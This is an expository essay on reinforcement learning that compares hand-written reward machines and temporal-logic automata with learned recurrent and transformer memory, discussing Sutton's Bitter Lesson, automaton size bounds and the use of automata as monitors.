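# Hand-written automata versus learned memory in reinforcement learning, as compute grows

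## Two ways for an agent to remember what has happened

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions work best. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The standard mathematics assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to the next choice, but many tasks break this assumption. For example, whether a delivery robot has done its job depends on what it picked up ten minutes ago.

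An agent with such a task needs memory, which designers can supply in two ways. They can write a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads events, and give the policy the automaton's current state as an input. Or they can use a neural network with its own memory, whose contents nobody chooses in advance. Automata appeal to people who have to check what a system will do. The scaling argument against them, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence, is that general methods that use more compute overtake methods with built-in human knowledge.

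### A task that the present state cannot judge

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee machine's cell, delivers it by stepping on the office's cell, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The task is to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking anything. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

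Movement on this grid has the Markov property, which says that the next state depends only on the current state and action:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the coffee-delivery task in which the agent observes only its position. Suppose the agent starts at cell (4, 6), with the coffee machine one cell to the left and the office two cells below. One walk goes left, right, down, down, and another goes down, down. Both end with the same move from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4), but the first, which visits the coffee machine, earns 1 and the second earns 0. No function of the current state and action can produce both rewards. A goal or reward that depends on the history of events in this way is called a non-Markovian objective.

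The policy has the same problem. The successful walk passes through (4, 6) twice, and the right move there is left on the first visit and down on the second. A policy that takes only the position as input has to treat both visits the same way. One extra bit, "has coffee", would fix both the reward and the policy. The two approaches differ in whether the designer or the training process picks that bit out of everything an agent might remember.

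### The reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton that reads events and pays out reward on its transitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it over a finite set P of propositions, each of which is true or false at any given step. For the task above, P = {coffee, office, decoration}. The machine itself is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the state in which the machine starts, and F is a set of terminal states that end the episode.
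- The transition function δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F takes the current state and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next state. (2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P.)
- The reward function δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ takes the same pair and returns a number.

This is a *simple* reward machine, which returns a number at each step. The general kind returns a reward function instead, but the difference doesn't matter for the coffee task. The reward machine for this task fits in a table of six rows, and its terminal states are "accept" and "reject".

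| Current state | Events now true | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | reject | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | decoration | reject | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | accept | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The successful walk has five labels, one for the starting cell and one for each move: {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The machine starts in u₀ and stays there on the first label, which is empty. The move left makes "coffee" true, so the machine goes to u₁. The move back to (4, 6) and the first move down make nothing true, so it stays in u₁. The last move makes "office" true, so the machine goes to "accept" and gives a reward of 1. The shorter walk has the labels {}, {}, {office}. On this walk the machine never leaves u₀, where the office counts as "anything else", and it gives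 no reward. If the labels are right, the reward is Markovian again over pairs of grid position and machine state, and ordinary learning algorithms apply.

A written machine also lets the learning algorithm learn from experience the agent didn't have. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has any coffee. The algorithm can look up that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 in u₁, and learn from that imagined experience as well as from the real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues built several learning methods on this access to the reward's structure, so the case for automata was first about learning speed, and arguments about safety came later.

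A labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, turns each raw step (the state before, the action, the state after) into the set of events that the automaton reads. On the grid, the function only has to look up a cell, but on a road labelling is harder. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at an intersection, which must judge from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is. If the car misjudges either, the automaton receives the wrong events and can end up in the wrong state, even if its rules are correct.

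### From a formula to an automaton

Transition tables are tedious to write for longer tasks, so many designers start from a formula. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. It combines propositions such as "coffee" using *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and operators for time. X φ ("next") holds at a step if φ holds at the following step. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that one. The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") stands for *true* U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

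Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, offer everyday cases. "Always stop at red lights" becomes G(red light → stop). An online shop's rule that nothing ships until the customer has paid could become ¬ship U paid, though this formula demands slightly more than the English sentence, because "until" also requires that the payment arrive at some point. The coffee task becomes

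F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

which follows the same pattern as an example in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), where the agent has to reach A, then B, then C, and avoid D throughout.

One way to turn such a formula into an automaton by hand is to rewrite it after each event into whatever the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. Logicians call this formula progression. An empty label leaves the coffee formula unchanged. After "coffee", the remainder is F office ∧ G ¬decoration. After "office", it is only G ¬decoration. A broken decoration at any point turns the remainder into *false*. Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton, and each event becomes an arrow between two of them. The four remainders here match the four states of the reward machine, except that the formula still bans breaking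 decorations after the delivery, whereas the reward machine has by then ended the episode.

This works in general for sequences that end. Any LTL formula over finite sequences translates into a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts a sequence exactly when its run stops in a final state (*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 2026). The designer can then turn the automaton into a reward machine by attaching a reward to the arrows that enter a final state. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits work from 2019 with automating this process. Tasks that never end need more elaborate automata. One standard type can grow doubly exponentially (*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2026), so a formula that fits on one line may have an automaton too large for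 anyone to read.

Reward machines can express everything that LTL can over finite sequences, as well as everything that regular expressions can, according to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025). LTL cannot express everything that reward machines can. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether the agent has visited the coffee machine an even number of times, but no LTL formula can, because LTL captures only those finite-state patterns that involve no counting in cycles. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes this correspondence between LTL and cycle-free patterns in detail. Reward machines cannot keep a count that may grow without limit, because they have finitely many states.

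### Memory that a network carries itself

A recurrent policy works without a list of propositions or a transition table. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the general scheme in two equations:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ),  yₜ = R(hₜ)

The hidden state h is a vector of numbers. The function f updates it from its previous value and the latest observation o, and the readout R turns it into action values or action probabilities. The first equation has the same form as an automaton's transition function. But the coffee machine has four named states, while h typically has hundreds of real-valued coordinates that no designer has given a meaning. From here on, "learned memory" means either a recurrent state of this kind or the attention context described below, which a network learns to use as a summary of the past.

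The long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores information about the past in a vector c, the cell state, and updates it by cₜ = gₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate g and the input gate i are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The forget gate sets how much of the old content is kept, and the input gate sets how much of the new candidate c̃ is added. To remember the coffee, an LSTM can open the input gate for one coordinate when the agent is on the coffee cell and keep that coordinate's forget gate close to 1 from then on. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative that Wang and colleagues use in their experiments, uses one gate for both jobs.

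A transformer keeps the earlier steps in its context instead of compressing them into a running summary, and at each new step it takes a weighted average over them. Step i produces a query vector, every step j up to i has a key and a value, and the weight on j's value grows with the match between i's query and j's key. At the office door, the query can match the coffee step directly, however long ago that step was, as long as it is still in the context. However, the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning on sequences.

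Linear recurrent networks, which Zhao and colleagues study, keep a running state. At each step they multiply it by a matrix and add the encoded input: zₖ = A zₖ₋₁ + φ(bₖ), where b is the recent input and φ encodes it. Because the update is linear in the state, a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel. The eigenvalues of A determine how long information lasts. If a coordinate shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step, the trace of an input keeps 37 percent of its size after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. Newer designs let the matrix depend on the input. In Gated DeltaNet, for example, each step can erase the value stored under one key and write another in its place, which is much closer to what an automaton does when it changes state.

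The training signal, usually the reward, has to single out the coffee, because nothing in these equations does. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for an agent with a memory update and an action rule, both with adjustable probabilities. After an episode, the algorithm adds up the reward from each step onwards and shifts the parameters in proportion to that sum, making *both* the memory update and the action at that step more likely. In the coffee task, every episode without a complete delivery gives zero reward, so the algorithm learns nothing about coffee until the agent completes a delivery by chance, whereas the hand-written machine contains the relevant distinction from the first step.

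The usual alternative is to train the memory to predict future observations, which gives a training signal at every step. But the memory can then leave out information the agent needs. In the coffee task, the agent observes only its position, and its next position depends on its current one and its move. The coffee bit doesn't help predict positions, so the memory need not store it unless it is also trained to predict the reward. Kar and colleagues compared their reward-trained memory with two predictive baselines of similar size on five non-Markovian tasks, and theirs did better overall.

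It is unclear how much the memory itself needs training. Wang and colleagues froze recurrent networks at their random starting values and trained only the layers around them. The frozen networks recalled information over hundreds of steps. They matched fully trained networks on most tasks and did modestly worse on a few, with 47 to 70 percent fewer trainable parameters. Apparently, a recurrent network often only has to keep the past recoverable, and most of the learning is in reading it out. This may not extend to every automaton-like task, since the same paper cites earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting.

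All these memories approximate the belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden facts given the whole history. When an agent cannot see everything that matters, the belief state is sufficient for choosing the best action. In the coffee task with perfect labels, the belief about "has coffee" is always 0 or 1, so a perfect learned memory would hold the same information as the state of the reward machine. The two camps disagree about how an agent should acquire that information.

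### The case for each

The first argument for written automata is that they are exact. The table treats the millionth event just as it treats the first, and the entry for "coffee" does not fade. The second is that they can be audited. An inspector can read six rows and see that no path through a broken decoration leads to a reward. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) argue in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* that when a single network runs a robot from camera to motor, engineers have few ways to specify what the robot must not do, or to check it afterwards. Their example of a robot that fastens screws is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows what an auditor would get. A lookup table sets the maximum torque for the thread and the material at 0.6 newton metres, the planner checks every step against the limit before the robot moves, and the log shows which rule applied. *The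 RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that requirements such as "never enter an unsafe state" are very hard to check in a deep network.

The third claim is that automata help agents transfer to new tasks. Replacing the event "coffee" with "mail" in the second row of the table gives the agent a new task. If the policy has learned to act on whatever automaton it receives, it may need no further training. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) uses this approach, giving the policy a description of the automaton's current state. Wickramarachchi and colleagues likewise promise quick adaptation to new products without retraining the whole system. They also acknowledge that purely symbolic methods struggle to connect symbols to noisy sensors, learn from experience and cope with complicated state spaces.

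*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the scaling argument. It argues that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method based on search and learning eventually overtakes it as computation gets cheaper. Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but observes that time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale. Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so designers should build in only the methods by which an agent can discover things for itself. "Has coffee" is the sort of content Sutton would leave out. It is the right distinction in a toy office, but a useful agent in a real office might also need to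 remember that the lift was out of order and that the last cup went cold on the way, which a designer would probably not have thought to put in the table.

### Three jobs for an automaton

A hand-written automaton can do three separate jobs, and the strength of the scaling argument against it depends on the job. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the three jobs as one.

A hand-written automaton can serve as memory, telling the policy where it stands in the task. Learned memory competes directly with it in this role and improves with data and compute. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows how this role differs from defining the reward. An agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears at random in one of two others, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The paper draws three reward machines for this task. All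 three give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, so they define success identically. But one carries no information about where the cookie might be and is useless as memory, while another has separate states for "no cookie", "a cookie somewhere", "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room". If a recurrent network learns to keep track of the cookie by itself, the agent no longer needs the automaton as memory, but the definition of success is unchanged.

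The second job is to define the objective. Sutton's essay is about how to find good behaviour, and it leaves open who decides what counts as good. An agent with more compute still won't learn that the decorations matter if its reward doesn't depend on them. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* that someone has to program the reward. A weaker form of the scaling argument still applies, because a person could describe the task in ordinary language and leave the scoring to a large learned model. The choice between the hand-written automaton and the learned model then depends on which comes closer to what the person meant.

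The third job is to monitor an agent's actions and perhaps block some of them (a monitor that blocks actions is called a shield). A monitor need not make the agent more capable, so it can be worth having even if the agent's own memory is excellent, but people must be able to rely on it when the agent goes wrong. Monitors can also be learned. Alamdari and colleagues compared language models acting as monitors with a hybrid in which a language model only labels the events and LTL does the reasoning over time. On rules whose events may lie far apart, such as "if a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid", the hybrid caught violations better, and even with small labelling models it matched or beat the strongest language models judging alone. The language models' accuracy fell as the events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. Larger models may well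 narrow that gap, but they would also improve the hybrid's labels, so growing compute does not automatically weaken the case for using an automaton as a monitor.

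## The historical record behind the scaling argument

The scaling argument rests on four fields in which researchers spent years building human expertise into their programs. In computer chess, most researchers tried to capture how good players understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search and special hardware. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into knowledge that would let a program search less, and Sutton calls that effort irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves.

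In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that used less of this knowledge and much more computation. Deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers wrote programs that detected edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced these programs.

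According to Sutton, computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a typical research project is too short for this to matter much, so researchers work as if the supply were fixed. With a fixed supply, adding knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Researchers can therefore make sensible choices for each project and still leave the field with methods that make poor use of the computation available later.

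### The argument as an induction

Sutton's essay is short and does not set its argument out formally. Applied to automata, the argument needs five premises:

1. In chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods overtook methods with built-in knowledge as computation grew.
2. Those fields are typical of the problems that designers of agents will face.
3. Computation will keep getting cheaper.
4. General methods can turn extra computation into better performance, which means that they can get enough data or practice and can tell a good result from a bad one.
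5. A hand-written automaton is knowledge of the same kind as the chess heuristics and the edge detectors.

If all five hold, learned memory will probably overtake written automata too. The essay's evidence mostly shows that the overtaking happened. It gives less support for treating the four fields as typical, since Sutton chose them as prominent examples and did not count cases that went the other way. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still apply after human-level AI arrives. Sutton called it an empirical observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70.

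The induction is hard to refute because "in the long run" has no fixed date. In Sutton's pattern, built-in knowledge helps at first, so a structured agent beating a general one at a single compute budget is not evidence against the induction, but a trend across budgets could be. If researchers trained both agents at budgets from 1 to 1,000 units of compute and the structured agent's lead stayed the same or grew, the induction would have failed for that task over that range. A defender could still argue that the general agent would win after a millionfold increase in compute, but that would be little help to an engineer who has to choose a design this year.

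Convolution, which designers build into vision networks, has faced a similar test. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filter at every position in an image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, and the first of his six objections was that people had designed convolution. Brooks thought that making a network learn it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Even Sutton's essay lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision networks still use. But in 2020, as Nottingham recounts in *the bitter lesson six years on*, the Vision Transformer dropped convolution and let every patch of an image attend to every other patch. It reached the state of the art once its developers trained it on more than 300 million images.

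### Where the human effort goes

Brooks's wider objection, that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it, has held up better. People still have to design the network, choose the training regime and assemble the data. Brooks would compare solutions by all the resources they use, including energy and human work. By that measure the coffee automaton needs very little, since it is a table of six rows, while an agent with learned memory needs a network, many practice episodes and someone to tune both. The saving matters less for a car, because the labelling function that recognises pedestrians is likely to be a large trained network, and the car needs it whether or not it uses an automaton.

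Brooks also warned that Moore's law was slowing, which matters because the scaling argument assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. So far, developers have kept building larger models anyway, partly by spending more. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, say the number of parameters in AI models doubles about every six months, compared with every two years for the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law.

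Large language models complicate the record because they apply massive computation to text that people wrote. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, from ICLR Blogposts, separates a soft reading of Sutton's lesson, that computation has historically beaten reliance on human knowledge, from a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Belle and Marcus criticize the hard reading in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. The soft reading is more plausible, but the ICLR post finds a weakness in comparing language models with game-playing programs. A Go program can generate any number of games, all equally reliable as data, whereas people have to write each good text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it.

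Sutton partly agrees. In the interview with Patel, he described language models as a way of both using massive computation and putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to supersede them. He made the same argument in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), but left open whether language models will be overtaken.

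The success of language models gives little support to hand-written automata, though. Language models learn human knowledge from data, and further training can revise it, whereas a transition table stays as its author wrote it. The same applies to AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, which Velasquez and colleagues offer as a counterexample to Sutton. It began by learning from 987,000 recorded games by the top 22 percent of players, and a version without the human strategies did worse than human amateurs. Velasquez and colleagues concede that longer training might have closed the gap. Recordings of good play are also examples for a general learner, so the AlphaStar result does not show whether hand-written rules would have remained useful.

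The critics have a better argument about scarce data. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued in an April 2019 reply that a designer with enough data can leave out most assumptions and rely on the data, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data run short (den Hengst, 2019). This challenges the premise that general methods can get enough training data. Velasquez and colleagues describe an off-road driving system, built around conservation laws from physics, that matched the best existing predictor of a vehicle's motion with 1 percent of the training data and 0.1 percent of the training time.

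That is a comparison at one point in time, so it fits Sutton's pattern as well as Welling's. The two arguments predict different outcomes only where data stay scarce. An agent in a good simulator can get more experience as compute grows, so Sutton's argument fully applies there. An agent that has to learn on a real machine without breaking it may never get enough experience for the general method to catch up. Velasquez and colleagues are less opposed to scaling than their title suggests, since they call their approach complementary to it.

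### Which parts of an automaton resemble the methods that lost

An automaton that serves as the agent's memory closely resembles the methods that lost. A person picked the state "has coffee" because it seemed important, much as vision researchers picked edges. Chess provides a smaller example. The pieces on the board do not show whether a king has moved, which rules out castling, or how often the position has occurred, which matters because a third occurrence allows a draw. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, received castling rights and a repetition count as ready-made inputs. DeepMind gave AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, the last 100 board positions so that the network could learn to predict draws from them. Both programs still relied on human-written rules to determine who had won.

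Sutton's current work would leave the agent to learn even more of the structure. In the OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture, which The Tech describes, the agent forms its own features and turns each one into a subproblem. It then learns an option, a way of acting that solves the subproblem, and learns what that option leads to. Such an agent would have to discover that getting coffee is a useful step, whereas the reward machine's author supplies that step. Sutton cannot yet show large-scale examples because OaK needs networks that keep learning reliably without forgetting, which researchers do not yet have. The historical trend favours learned memory and learned subtasks, but it is no guide to when they will be good enough.

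In all four of Sutton's fields, competing researchers agreed on what counted as success, such as checkmate or a correct transcript. The general methods won by meeting that standard better, without changing it. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary: in chess it is to win the game, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. So the four cases are not evidence that a learned objective would beat a hand-written one.

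But a designer can include a heuristic in an objective without noticing. Suppose the agent finds a fresh cup of coffee in the kitchen and delivers it. The person who wanted coffee would be satisfied, but the reward machine would stay in u₀ and give no reward, because "coffee" becomes true only at the coffee machine. That row of the table prescribes a method, unlike the rows about decorations, since the person would object to a broken vase however it broke. Designers can check each row by asking whether they would mind if the agent got the same result another way. If they would not, the row is a heuristic, and the scaling argument applies to it.

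Learned methods may also replace hand-written objectives. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user reports being. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally. Users could express dissatisfaction without knowing any formal logic, but their feedback would arrive only after the agent had acted, and an inspector cannot tell in advance what the network will reward by reading it.

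### Learned proof search and an exact checker

In a recent example from mathematics, a learned system finds proofs and a hand-written program checks them. The proofs are written in Lean, a formal language for mathematical statements and proofs, and the checker is a small program that verifies every step. *AlphaProof*, the system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is modelled on AlphaZero and learns to find Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with the proving system. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Learned provers have become much stronger since then, and mathematicians still use Lean to check the provers' output.

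In AlphaProof, a learned system that improves with scale searches for proofs, while Lean, an explicit system, checks them. Because Lean rejects invalid proofs, AlphaProof could practise on its own output without anyone reading it, which helped the search to scale. A less exact checker would have caused more problems as the search grew, since a system that tries millions of candidates is likely to find invalid proofs that the checker accepts. If the same holds for agents, more compute makes an exact reward or monitor more valuable, even as it makes hand-written memory less valuable.

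How well it carries over depends on whether people can write down what they want. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician had in mind. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the identity (a − b) + b = a fails whenever b is larger than a. A mathematician who forgets this can state a false theorem or prove something unintended. Still, a theorem statement is usually short and built from definitions that many other proofs have used, and experts can normally compare it with an informal version they agree on.

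"Deliver the coffee without breaking anything" has no such agreed formal version. The only breakable objects the task's reward machine covers are decorations, so an agent that knocks a laptop off a desk on its way to the office still earns its reward of 1. Lean can also read every symbol of a proof directly, whereas an automaton depends on a labelling function to identify what happened.

Failures also do more harm outside mathematics. Lean can reject a million bad proofs without harming anyone. The reward machine enters its "reject" state only after the agent has broken a decoration, so a monitor meant to prevent the damage also needs a way to predict what an action will do.

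## What an automaton guarantees, and on what conditions

Pairing the environment's state with the reward machine's state makes the reward Markovian again, as in the coffee task. A short proof shows why this works in general and why the best policy needs no other information about the past.

### Pairing the two states

Suppose the environment is in state s, the machine is in state u, and the agent takes action a. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The labelling function then reports the events σ = L(s, a, s′), and the machine's table gives its next state and the reward:

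u′ = δᵤ(u, σ),  r = δᵣ(u, σ)

The next pair and the reward depend only on s, u, a and the random draw of s′, so the pairs (s, u) are the states of an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment with the Markov property. This larger MDP is the product of the environment and the machine.

Memory beyond the machine's state u would not help. That state is a function of the history, so any policy that uses the whole history also works on the product and earns the same reward there. In a finite MDP with discounted rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every policy that depends on the history. On the product, the current state is (s, u). *Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte and colleagues, states that the returns are equal, and *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) adds that optimal strategies on the product need no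 further memory.

In the coffee task, the successful walk passes through cell (4, 6) twice, first as the pair ((4, 6), u₀) and later as ((4, 6), u₁). Suppose each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9 and no decorations are in the way. In u₀, moving left leads to the reward on the fourth move and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, while moving down first is worth only 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. In u₁, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.729. The better move therefore changes from left to down, and a policy that reads the pair can choose correctly both times.

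The product has more states for the agent to learn about. For example, a grid of 100 cells and a machine with two non-terminal states give 200 pairs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) measures the effect as regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. For a general-purpose algorithm on the product, worst-case regret grows at least with the square root of the number of machine states, so four times as many states can double it. An algorithm that uses the machine's known table can avoid this growth because it only has to learn the environment.

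The proof assumes that the labelling function returns the right events, that the table describes the task its author meant, and that the agent observes s. If a door in the office is locked and the agent cannot see the lock, the next cell depends on something missing from the pair.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

When the agent receives only an observation o, the machine has to supply whatever the observation leaves out. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if, for every history that any policy can produce,

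P(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = P(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

If the latest observation o, the machine state u and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does, then an optimal policy over pairs (o, u) is optimal for the whole problem.

The definition of a perfect machine requires more than correct rewards. In the cookie task, where a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, the machine that is useless as memory still gives every reward correctly. The four-state machine, which tracks where the cookie might be, is perfect. Perfection is sufficient for optimal behaviour but not necessary, because a three-state machine also supports an optimal policy, which presses the button, tries the blue room and then tries the green one.

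*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which the smallest machine leaves out something the agent needs. The agent must pick up a key, enter a locked room that contains a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It sees only which area it is in. Two machine states, "toilet reached" and "toilet not reached", are enough to predict every reward. But in the corridor outside the locked room, an agent with this machine cannot tell whether to go in or go back for the key. The paper therefore adds a second automaton, which predicts the next observation and so has to record whether the agent has the key.

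A person who writes an automaton from a description of the goal can easily make the same omission, since the goal may not mention the key. Learned memory has an advantage because training can pick up any part of the past that affects the reward, including parts that affect it only through what the agent can do.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, but some environments have no perfect machine. For example, suppose a hidden lamp is permanently on or permanently off, and a sensor reads it correctly 80 percent of the time. Each "on" reading multiplies the odds that the lamp is on by four, and each "off" reading divides them by four. The number of "on" readings minus the number of "off" readings can be any whole number, and each value gives a different forecast for the next reading. A machine with finitely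 many states cannot produce infinitely many forecasts, so it cannot be perfect here, although a small machine may still be good enough for the task.

### How large the automaton can get

The coffee formula needs only four automaton states, but a short formula can need far more. Take the family

F(coffee ∧ Xⁿ office)

where Xⁿ stands for n copies of "next". The formula says that at some point the agent is at the coffee machine and exactly n steps later it is at the office. A deterministic automaton has to remember which of the last n steps had coffee, because any of them could turn out to be the one that counts. That makes 2ⁿ patterns, plus one accepting state. A nondeterministic automaton, which may guess which coffee step will count and then start a countdown, needs only n + 2 states.

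A second exponential appears when the formula compares longer pieces of the past. Suppose an agent passes parcels with n-bit tags, reading one bit per step, and then reaches a gate that displays a tag. The agent succeeds if it has passed a parcel with that tag. The formula needs one comparison per bit, so it stays short. But there are 2ⁿ possible tags, and the automaton's state must record which of them it has read. If two different sets of tags led to the same state, the gate could display a tag that belongs to only one of them, and the automaton would be wrong in one of the two cases. It therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, one for each set of tags.

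| n | Coffee formula, nondeterministic | Coffee formula, deterministic | Tag formula, deterministic (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 256 |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 7 | 33 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,025 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

*Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) traces the two exponentials to the two steps of the traditional translation. A formula of length n first becomes a nondeterministic automaton with up to about 2ⁿ states, and making that automaton deterministic can add another exponential. No translation can avoid the double exponential for LTL as a whole. It is not limited to endless tasks, because *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that a standard proof of the lower bound uses a language in which a finite stretch of events always determines whether a sequence is accepted.

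Software can work around much of this by building only the states the agent reaches. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) does this with automata whose states are labelled with formulas describing what remains to be done. Building fewer states helps the agent more than it helps an inspector. If the automaton is large, the inspector has to check the task's original formula instead and trust the program that translates it into an automaton.

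### Tasks that never end

A final state makes sense only if the task can finish. A Büchi automaton suits a robot that must keep visiting a charging station indefinitely, because it accepts an endless run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

A deterministic Büchi automaton still cannot express every LTL formula. One example is FG yellow, "eventually stay in the yellow zone for good", because the automaton would have to determine, each time the robot enters the zone, whether that stay will be the last. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this with a single guess. It has two deterministic parts, and a run may jump once from the first to the second. For FG yellow, the first part is one waiting state. The jump leads to an accepting state, where the run stays while the robot is in the zone. If the robot leaves the zone, the run goes to a dead end.

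In reinforcement learning, the jump becomes an extra action that the agent can take once it reaches a place where it can stay in the zone. Abate and colleagues prefer these automata because designers can turn visits to accepting states into rewards, and because suitable translations let the agent make the guess without reducing its chance of success. However, *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives their worst-case size as doubly exponential and describes this as asymptotically optimal.

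### Why one rare transition can decide everything

Even with the right automaton, the agent has to learn how the environment behaves. The usual standard for learning from finitely many samples is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on its unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms for discounted rewards can meet this standard.

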